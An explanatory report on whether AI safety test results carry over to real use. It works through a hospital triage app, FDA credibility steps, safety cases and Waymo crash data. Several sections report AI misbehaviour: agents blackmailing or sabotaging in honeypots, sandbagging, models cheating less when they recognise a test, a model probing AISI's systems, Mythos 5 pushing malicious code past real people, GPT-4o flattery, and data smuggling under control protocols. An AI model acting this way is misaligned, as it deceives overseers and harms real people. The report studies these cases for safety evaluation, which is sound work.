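A change of language can alter both the model's behaviour and the right answer. In the test of chatbots on voting questions, Spanish questions produced refusals, errors and missing answers more than twice as often as English ones. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, applies Pearl and Bareinboim's idea to the labels that testers attach to a model's answers. Languages differ in how people quote others, show politeness and make indirect requests, so testers need to recheck a judgement about what a message means in English when they work in another language.

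In Use B, a patient might write "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing" before describing stroke symptoms. That opening could be politeness or a real sign that the symptoms are mild, depending on the language and perhaps the region. Translating the test cases would not show which it is, so the hospital needs doctors who speak the language to decide the right answers.

The grader may not carry over either. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers asked language models to grade by modified definitions of safety. The models changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, although following the new definitions would have required changing more than 15%. A hospital that gives an existing grader its own definition of dangerous advice could get grades that mostly follow the old definition.

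### From chat to agents

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on whether good behaviour carries over from one task to another. It examines three honeypots, which are test scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In these, an AI agent with its own goal could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

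Some Claude 4 models did such things. Kutasov and colleagues think the main reason was a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. That training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining the temptation, in scenarios written to resemble the honeypots, only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

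Despite those promising figures, training on test-like cases did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

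A quite different set of examples worked better. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the model for advice, and the model used no tools and was not in a dilemma itself. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these conversations improved results on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The resulting model also did better on an audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour.

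Similarity to the new setting was therefore a poor guide to what would carry over. The quality of the answers mattered more. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as before training. This supports their view that the model learned reasons it could apply elsewhere, although they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

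The experiments used smaller Claude models and Anthropic's own tests. Seven months after the first article, Lindsey, who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that good behaviour can carry over to a very different task, but Lindsey warns developers not to count on it. A hospital that wanted to turn Use B into an agent that books appointments should therefore test the agent's actions, even if the model behaves well in chat.

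### Fine-tuning and new names

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their methods lasted through a further stage of training. However, that stage used tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a hospital fine-tuned the model for Use A on 50,000 old discharge letters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that training on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. The models they used are old, but a hospital has no good reason to assume that its own fine-tuning is harmless.

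Even renaming an AI system might affect its safety. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then relied less on its safety training and more on how AIs behave in stories in its training data. Product makers often rename the assistant, and few would expect that to affect safety. The finding comes from a fictional dilemma and may not apply to medical advice, but a hospital can easily avoid this uncertainty by testing the app under the name that patients will see.

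### Finding a capability and failing to find it

If a model writes working code to break into a server even once, evaluators in other settings can no longer claim that it lacks the ability. If it fails, it may still be capable, because the failure could be due to poor instructions, missing tools, too little time or an unsuitable test.

A model might also do badly on purpose to conceal what it can do. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* describes this problem, known as sandbagging. A dangerous system that did this could pass tests that should have triggered extra safeguards.

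The more likely a test is to detect a dangerous ability, the more a negative result lowers the chance that the model has it. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If their test would detect the ability 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 4%. If it would detect the ability 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%. A company that cites a negative result as evidence should therefore show that its test detects the ability in models known to have it.

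Searches for bad behaviour have the same weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a program to look for cheating in records of its tests, and it calls the resulting figures lower bounds because the program may have missed some attempts. In one of the clearest examples, a configuration mistake had made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Seeing that behaviour once established that it could happen, even though nobody had designed a test for it.

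Testers also have to check that a positive result doesn't come from a grading mistake or a memorised answer. A demonstration with special tools doesn't prove that the model can do the same without them. Neither a demonstration nor a benchmark failure shows how often the behaviour will occur in use.

### Models that recognise a test

The reasoning so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may not hold if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes two ways a model could exploit this ability. It could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, or it could appear safer and more cooperative than it is. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the test and the real use would then differ in how the model responds to the same type of case, a difference that reweighting can't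 correct for.

A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

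The result covers one task, which peralice chose because the model cheated on it, and the post calls the findings very tentative. It is still worrying for anyone who reads benchmark scores, because a tester who saw only the 7% would think the new version had nearly stopped cheating on this task. Without the extra sentence, the new version did improve, but by much less.

Researchers have also directly changed a model's awareness of being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing signs of this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding them reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it suggests that awareness itself affects the model's behaviour.

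It also casts doubt on some good scores. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests of misalignment, but it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic had also trained it on cases resembling its honeypots, which gives a second reason not to assume that its perfect score carries over to real use.

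Detecting a model's awareness that it is being tested is getting harder. Testers have mostly looked for it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A newer method translates a model's internal activity into text. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the method found signs of awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of the 16 evaluations in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. On seven of those ten, the model had never mentioned a test. But the method also gave a reading of about 4% on conversations from real use, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence.

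A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This is sensible because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could do the same after release.

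Newer models did better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Both may have contributed. Repeating the tests with that awareness suppressed, as in the work Hobbhahn describes, would help separate the two effects.

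Test recognition is a real but limited problem for the two hospital uses. If the model in Use B hasn't learned that a symptom is dangerous, recognising a test won't help it. Recognition matters more for behaviour that a model can vary, such as taking a shortcut when nobody seems to be checking. In Use A, the model might read every page of a record during a test and skim it in daily use. Shadow deployment is a good defence because the tool gets the same live records as it would in use, with nothing to mark them as a test. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend comparing pre-release results with those from real use. If the tool makes more errors on live records than on similar test records, the hospital should find out why before it relies on the test again.

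### What to keep and what to measure again

| Change | What tends to carry over | What to measure again | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different mix of the same types of patient | The error rate for each type | The mix, and any type with few cases in the original test | Only the weights in the average differ |
| Fewer emergencies | Sensitivity and specificity, if the emergencies are equally easy to recognise | The share of alerts that are real, and how staff respond to them | False alarms come from the patients without an emergency, who are now more numerous |
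| Another hospital | Weaknesses already found in the model | Errors in a local sample, and the final letters or decisions | Staff write notes, order tests and check drafts differently |
| Another language | Some of the model's medical knowledge | Errors, refusals, the right answers and the grader | The same words can signal different things, and models can be less reliable |
| Chat to an agent with tools | Abilities shown in chat | Harmful actions and shortcuts | Safety training on chat alone was not enough for agents |
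| Fine-tuning or a new name | Much of the model's general ability | Refusals and other safety behaviour | Harmless training data can weaken refusals, and a new name may change behaviour |
| A test to real use | Abilities and failures that testers observed | Good behaviour, using inputs that look exactly like live ones | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |

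## Stating a safety claim that holds for one use

After testing its symptom app (Use B), a hospital may have benchmark scores, thousands of graded emergency cases and the results of a pilot, but it still has to decide whether to switch the app on. Steps 4 to 7 of the FDA's procedure cover that decision. Safety engineers also set out the reasoning behind such a decision in a document called a safety case.

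### From a plan to a decision

In step 4, the company writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility. FDA wants the company to explain how it kept its test data independent of the data it used to build the model, for example by taking the test data from a different trial or health system. The company also describes how it established the right answers and how reliable that method is. It explains why the test data suit the context of use and gives a confidence interval with every performance estimate.

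For Use B, the plan would contain the acceptance criterion (a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, tested on 2,995 emergencies) and a rule for excluding unreadable messages. The test allows no misses, so excluding a single missed emergency after seeing the app's answer could turn a fail into a pass.

The company runs the tests in step 5 and reports the results, along with every departure from the plan, in step 6. Some departures hardly matter, such as replacing a doctor who fell ill, but others change what was tested. If the supplier updated the model after 1,800 of the 2,995 emergencies, the tests covered two systems. Even with no misses, the results would support an upper limit on the miss rate of only about 1 in 600 for the old version and 1 in 400 for the new one.

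Step 7 is to judge whether the evidence is adequate, and either the company or the FDA can conclude that it isn't. The FDA's two worked examples, the drug trial and the vials, stop after step 3 because, the agency says, the right tests depend on details of each programme that an invented example can't capture. That is a fair reason, but companies still have no official example of the hardest step.

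### When the evidence falls short

Suppose the app misses 4 of the 2,995 emergencies. The best estimate of its miss rate is about 1.3 in 1,000, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Some of the FDA's options for a company in this position are more promising for the hospital than others.

The hospital could support the claim with other evidence. If a nurse had to approve any advice to stay at home, the model would have less influence. To reduce misses from 3 in 1,000 to below 1 in 1,000, nurses would have to catch more than two thirds of the app's misses, and the hospital would have to measure whether they do.

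Testing more helps a good system that was unlucky. But an app with a true miss rate of 1 in 3,000 would miss four or more of these emergencies only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 750, a larger test will make the failure clearer.

The hospital could add controls. For example, if two of the missed patients described breathlessness in words that the danger-sign filter lacked, the hospital could add those words. It would then need new test cases, because it used the old ones to choose the fix.

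The developer could use a fixed protocol to determine how urgent each case is, and use the language model only to conduct the conversation. That would be a different system, so most of the testing would start again.

**The hospital can narrow or reject the use.** If three of the four missed patients were over 75, excluding that age group might leave one miss in 2,200 emergencies, but a test with one miss needs about 4,740 emergencies to support the limit. The hospital would also have chosen the age cutoff after seeing the results, and any four failures are likely to have something in common by chance. It should therefore test the narrower use on new cases.

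The FDA's list does not include relaxing the limit. A hospital might have a good reason to relax it, for instance if patients currently have nobody to ask. But the hospital should have chosen its comparator before the test, and its report should show that the limit changed.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain has required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce one since the 1990s. The requirement followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have them too.

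The claim is what the author wants the reader to accept. The evidence is the test results, records and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. If a test report has excellent evidence but no argument, its readers have to guess why 2,995 cases from hospital records are relevant to next winter's patients.

Authors usually break the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, the author writes the context in a separate box attached to a claim, and that context applies to everything below the claim. If evidence comes from another setting, the author needs a further claim that the result carries over, which makes it harder to use one hospital's result in an argument about another without justifying it.

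### A short safety case for Use B

Suppose the hospital chooses to have nurses approve advice to stay at home. Its main claim might read:

> Among adults who write to version 4.1 of the app in English or Spanish within 30 days of leaving this hospital, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those with an emergency will receive advice to stay at home. The danger-sign filter is on, and a nurse approves all such advice. The claim does not cover children, pregnancy or mental health crises.

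The limit is for all users together, not for each language separately.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The people using the app are those the claim covers | Sign-up with a discharge code; testers posing as parents of sick children | The app can't always tell when an adult is asking about a child |
| The app alone misses few emergencies | 4 misses in 2,995 emergencies | Staff reconstructed the messages, and the records omit people who stayed at home |
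| Nurses catch most of those misses | Nurses caught 45 of 50 planted errors | Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones |
| Patients understand the advice and act on it | A supervised pilot with follow-up calls | A pilot includes few real emergencies |
| The app doesn't send too many people to hospital | A random sample of ordinary conversations | The mix of patients changes with the season |
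| The hospital is running the version it tested | Version records and a contract with the supplier | The supplier might change something without saying so |

The second and third rows together support the number in the main claim. The app alone misses fewer than about 3.4 in 1,000 emergencies, and nurses overlook fewer than 22% of the planted errors, each at 97.5% confidence. Both bounds therefore hold together with at least 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives about 0.75 in 1,000, which is within the limit.

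However, the multiplication works only if nurses are as good at catching the app's real misses as they are at catching planted ones. That is doubtful, because a vague message could mislead both the app and the nurse. If nurses caught only 60% of the real misses, the upper limit would be about 1.4 in 1,000 and the claim would fail. This is the weakest part of the argument, and more test emergencies of the same kind wouldn't fix it. The hospital could instead show nurses the messages behind the app's actual misses, mixed in with others, and phone a sample of patients whom both the app and the nurse told to stay home.

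The fourth row matters because the main claim is about advice, and patients can come to harm even after receiving good advice. A hospital would need different evidence to claim that fewer patients will die.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's safety case

Driverless cars have the most developed safety cases of any product that depends on machine learning. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, with Koopman as principal author, sets out what such a case should cover. The developer has to define where and when the car can drive (its operational design domain), identify the hazards there, and argue with evidence that it has dealt with them. The standard doesn't specify a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. It includes long lists of prompts covering hazards and gaps in reasoning that are easy to overlook. It also requires an independent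 assessment and measurements during use that would reveal a false claim.

UL 4600 lets developers choose their own safety target, so the same standard can apply to robotaxis and delivery robots. But a developer can conform to it with a weak target, so an assessor has to judge whether the target is reasonable.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses its own safety case to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready for release, aiming for an "absence of unreasonable risk." It separately uses its published crash statistics afterwards to check whether the process worked. A car could crash less often than human drivers and still have an unacceptable defect.

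The crash statistics cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer that injured anyone, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

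These are the results by area. The numbers of serious crashes follow from the published rates and mileage:

| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Reduction | Serious crashes: expected from human drivers | Serious crashes: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | about 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | about 33 | 2 |
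| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | about 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | about 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | about 2 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers in these five areas. The cars often drive empty, but that probably explains little of the result. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so there is often nobody inside to hurt. However, Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars. Airbags also go off whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

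IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also provides independent support. It describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. The study examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

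The two analyses differ more in their results for individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, and, from a small sample, a 4% increase in Austin. The studies covered different periods and counted different crashes, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The claim "safer than human drivers" is incomplete unless it specifies the type of crash as well as the place.

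### What Waymo's results don't show about other places

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. The comparison therefore does not cover eight of them, including Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

Waymo argues that its safety carries over to new cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's example of Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over their first 5.4 million miles. This is good evidence that the claim holds for injury crashes in general. Waymo also notes that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance and that its cars had none. This is very weak evidence about serious crashes, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Even over 8.6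 million miles, such a fleet would have about a 15% chance of having none.

Injury crashes fell substantially in all five areas, so it is reasonable to expect a reduction in San Diego. The size of the reduction is harder to predict. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies fairly little between areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the rate for human drivers varies from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentage reduction in a new city will therefore depend heavily on how safely people already drive there.

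Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the comparison can't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers in Denver's snow. Waymo also acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone. (Kalra and Paddock's best case required 275 million miles without a death.) And because the data combine every software version since the service began, they don't give a separate crash rate for the current one.

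The comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets because Waymo had driven few miles on freeways. The safety claim should specify the road type, because Waymo's cars soon had problems on highways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in which they drove into closed construction areas on highways around Phoenix and San Francisco. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off highways but kept them running on surface streets, which is an example of the FDA's option of narrowing the use.

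In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, so a table of crashes would not have revealed it, even with freeways included. A safety case should have a separate claim for each serious hazard, because a good average can hide a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

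Lin and colleagues argue that a comparison like this can't support conclusions beyond the conditions it matched. They propose an "evaluation contract" that specifies the capability, the outcome, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, the data collection method, and the comparator. Waymo's comparison specifies these fairly well, but many headlines about it omit the conditions of use.

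### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers and the UK's AISI have begun to write safety cases for language models, mostly about severe risks. In 2025, researchers from AISI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. It argues that a language-model agent used inside a hypothetical AI company would fail if it tried to smuggle out sensitive data. Testers replace the agent with a model told to smuggle data out, and measure how often the company's safeguards stop it. The argument depends on those particular safeguards, so it would not apply to a customer who used the same model without them.

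Also in 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of the company or its customers. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how people were using it at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a draft and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

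Both documents state where the model runs and who oversees it, as a safety case should. Neither would help the hospital much with Use B, because a model that never sabotages anyone can still tell a patient having a stroke to rest.

### Confirmation bias and other objections

The most serious criticism is that the format encourages confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

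The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish." People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open, and the company that was supposed to provide independent advice had not examined the work properly.

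One response is to record the counter-evidence in the safety case. Its writers list every reason anyone can think of that a claim might be false, and mark each as resolved, accepted or still open. For Use B, an entry might read: "Relatives type messages for older patients and leave out symptoms. Open." A reader can see how many doubts remain, and a hospital can refuse to launch the app while any serious one is open. This helps only if someone has a reason to add entries. The hospital could pay outside doctors to look for emergencies that the app and the nurse would both miss, and publish what they find.

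Critics also object that a safety case rarely puts a number on its overall confidence. Suppose each of the six sub-claims for Use B is 95% likely to be true. The chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how far the doubts overlap, and a reader who saw six convincing rows might assume it was near the top of that range. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve proposed formulas for combining confidence across an argument and found that they could give implausible results. A sensible compromise is to calculate confidence where there is a sample, as with the 4 misses in 2,995, and to describe the remaining doubts in words. For example, the hospital shouldn't put a percentage on the doubt that the planted errors may be too easy, because nobody has measured it.

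The third objection is that developers judge their own work. Independent review is the obvious answer, but the reviewer needs information that the developer holds. Lin and colleagues note that Waymo's detailed mileage data makes a fair comparison possible, but that Waymo has an interest in the result. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis, but the insurance institute's researchers still relied on mileage that Waymo had provided voluntarily. They couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies, which don't publish their mileage.

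The Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so the hospital should check what its reviewer actually does. A reviewer of Use B should be able to read individual conversations, run new cases, and publish a disagreement without the hospital's permission. The hospital should also decide in advance who can stop the launch. The team that built the app is still judging its own work if it both answers the reviewer's objections and decides whether those answers are good enough.

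## Changes after release

Every condition in the hospital's claim about the symptom app (Use B), from the software version to the nurses' approval, can change after launch, sometimes without anyone deciding to change it. A claim that was true in January could therefore become false by June, even if the hospital made no mistakes in its testing.

### How a true claim becomes false

The most obvious cause of change after release is an update to the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew the update within days. The company's tests had looked good, but it said that none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Rerunning old tests after an update reveals only the kinds of failure they cover, so someone also has to read new conversations.

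Arnold & Porter list three ways a generative AI device can change: the manufacturer updates or retrains it, the model keeps evolving in use, or another company updates the foundation model it is built on. The hospital may not hear about the third kind. Innolitics has proposed running the same tests every night, so that a change in the results reveals an unannounced update. This works if the change in results is larger than the usual variation between runs.

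New instructions, filters or tools can matter as much as a new model. If the hospital gives the app access to patients' records, the old tests were done on a different system.

The users and their cases can also change while the software stays the same. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists changes, often called data drift, in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and healthcare infrastructure. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts after COVID-19 changed the mix of patients.

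People may come to rely on a system more, and their own skills may fade. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. But a similar decline among the nurses in Use B would make the whole system less safe, even if the app's error rate stayed the same.

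Finally, people find new uses. Doctors might start copying the discharge summaries from Use A into insurance claims, which nobody described or tested.

| Change | What would reveal it | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Notice from the supplier; nightly tests | Tests of emergencies and false alarms, plus a reading of new conversations |
| New instructions, filters or tools | A log of every part of the configuration | Tests of whatever the change could affect, including new failures it might introduce |
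| Different users or cases | Weekly figures on language, age, message length and symptoms | The mix of cases, and new test cases if familiar cases now look different |
| More reliance on the system | Planted errors, repeated every few months; time spent on each check | The catch rate, and with it the rating for model influence |
| A new use | Reading random conversations without a fixed list of topics | Everything, starting with the question of interest, unless the hospital blocks the use |

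Planted errors are especially important for Use B. The app may miss as many as 3.4 in 1,000 emergencies, so the hospital's claim holds only if nurses catch at least 71% of those misses. Nurses caught 90% of the planted errors before launch. If they caught only 32 of 50 (64%) a year later, the hospital could no longer support its claim.

### Life-cycle maintenance

In its 2025 draft guidance on AI for drugs, the FDA uses the term "life cycle maintenance" for planned work to check that a model stays suitable for its context of use. Many models in drug applications don't need this work, because a company runs them on fixed data and the FDA assesses the results once. Maintenance matters for models that stay in use, and the FDA's main example is manufacturing. The system that checks vials for a wrong fill level might run for ten years, and a new lamp or glass supplier could change its images even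 if nobody changes the model.

The company writes a plan that covers the performance measures, how often it will check them, and what will trigger a new test. A higher-risk model needs a more detailed plan and closer oversight. The factory's quality system includes the plan. For a model specific to one product or process, the company also puts a summary in its application to sell the drug. After a change, the company may have to repeat some of the original credibility work, including retraining and retesting. It reports any change that affects the model's performance to the FDA.

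Companies can also ask the FDA to agree in advance on which changes they may make without a new submission. The draft doesn't specify how large a drop in performance should trigger a retest, so each company has to propose and defend its own figure.

### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA has a more developed version of advance agreement for medical devices. As Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains, the traditional rules assume "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to make a significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its marketing application, and the FDA authorizes them along with the device.

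Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI devices highlighted a February 2020 plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance asks for three parts. The entries for Use B are illustrative:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for Use B |
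|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Add new phrases for breathlessness to the danger-sign filter |
| Modification protocol | Data, any retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and the procedure for release | Test on emergencies the developers haven't seen; meet the limits on misses and false alarms; release to 5% of users first; keep the old version ready |
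| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | The new phrases should catch more emergencies but may send more people with a cold to hospital |

If the new filter fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Opening the app to children would need a separate submission, because it changes the intended use.

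This works well for a filter because the manufacturer can list its changes. Changes to generative AI, as Hall Render point out, are hard to specify fully in advance. A plan to "replace the model with its successor" describes almost nothing, so its safety depends entirely on the tests in the protocol. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows the risk of relying on those tests alone.

Frequent updates also leave little time to learn from real use. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles only about 250 of Use B's 1,000 yearly emergencies. Even if a version misses none of them, that result would only support the claim that its miss rate is below 1.2%, which is twelve times the limit in the hospital's claim. The hospital would therefore need a large set of fresh test emergencies for every update.

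The FDA's 2026 discussion paper leaves open how much permission a manufacturer should need to change a generative AI device. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from documenting the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorization before making it.

### Three ways to monitor a released system

The 2026 paper suggests three kinds of monitoring, which Wilson Sonsini describes in some detail. All three compare the device's performance with its results before release, and each misses different problems.

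In periodic benchmarking, the manufacturer retests the device against thresholds it set in advance, both on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. This is good at detecting changes in the software, but if the test questions stay the same, it can't detect that patients have started asking different ones.

In clinician review, qualified, independent clinicians grade a sample of real inputs and outputs against fixed criteria. They see what patients now ask, but usually not what happened to them afterwards.

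Degradation monitoring looks for drift in the patients, the data or the parts of the model. For Use B, the hospital could track the share of messages in Spanish, the share of patients the app sends to hospital, and how often nurses overrule it. These figures are easy to collect and cover every conversation, but they show only that something has changed. A rise in alerts in January could be due to a decline in the app's performance or a bad flu season, and someone has to read conversations to find out which.

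The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring. They could check every conversation, but the hospital would have to test them too, and retest them when their models changed.

### How long a weekly review takes

Suppose doctors read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week from an app that gives harmful advice in 1% of its conversations. They should find about two failures a week. If an unannounced update doubles the rate to 2%, they should find about four. But one week with four failures is weak evidence of a change, because 14% of weeks would have four or more even at the old rate.

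The hospital could raise an alarm in any week with at least six failures. At the old rate, this would cause a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. At the new rate, each week has a 21% chance of triggering the alarm, so the hospital would notice the increase after about five weeks on average. It would need ten weeks to have a 90% chance of noticing.

Combining the results from several weeks works better. Over five weeks, the doctors read 1,000 conversations and expect 10 failures at the old rate or 20 at the new one. If 16 or more failures trigger an alarm, the hospital has about an 85% chance of detecting the doubled rate and about a 5% chance of a false alarm in each five-week period. Detecting the increase takes longer if the doctors overlook some failures.

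The delay hardly depends on how many people use the app, but the harm grows with use. During those five weeks, the hospital's app would have about 1,900 conversations and cause 19 more failures than before. A national service with 10 million conversations a year would cause about 9,600 more. A larger service should review more conversations because each week of delay leads to more failures.

Missed emergencies are far too rare for this method. A sample of 200 conversations contains only about ten emergencies. If the app and nurses together miss 1 emergency in 1,000, the reviewers will find one miss every 100 weeks on average. If an update tripled the miss rate, they would still wait about 33 weeks for the first one, and a single miss wouldn't show that the rate had risen.

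The hospital can do much better by searching where misses are likely to appear. It could check its emergency department's records every day for patients the app had told to stay home in the previous 48 hours. That search would cover all the app's users, though it would not find anyone who went to another hospital or died at home. Nurses' corrections are another good source, because each may reveal an error the app would have made without them.

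### Why official records may not measure safety

Regulators and hospitals already keep records of failures. Lin and colleagues argue that data people collect for compliance often can't show whether a system is getting safer. Their main examples come from driverless cars.

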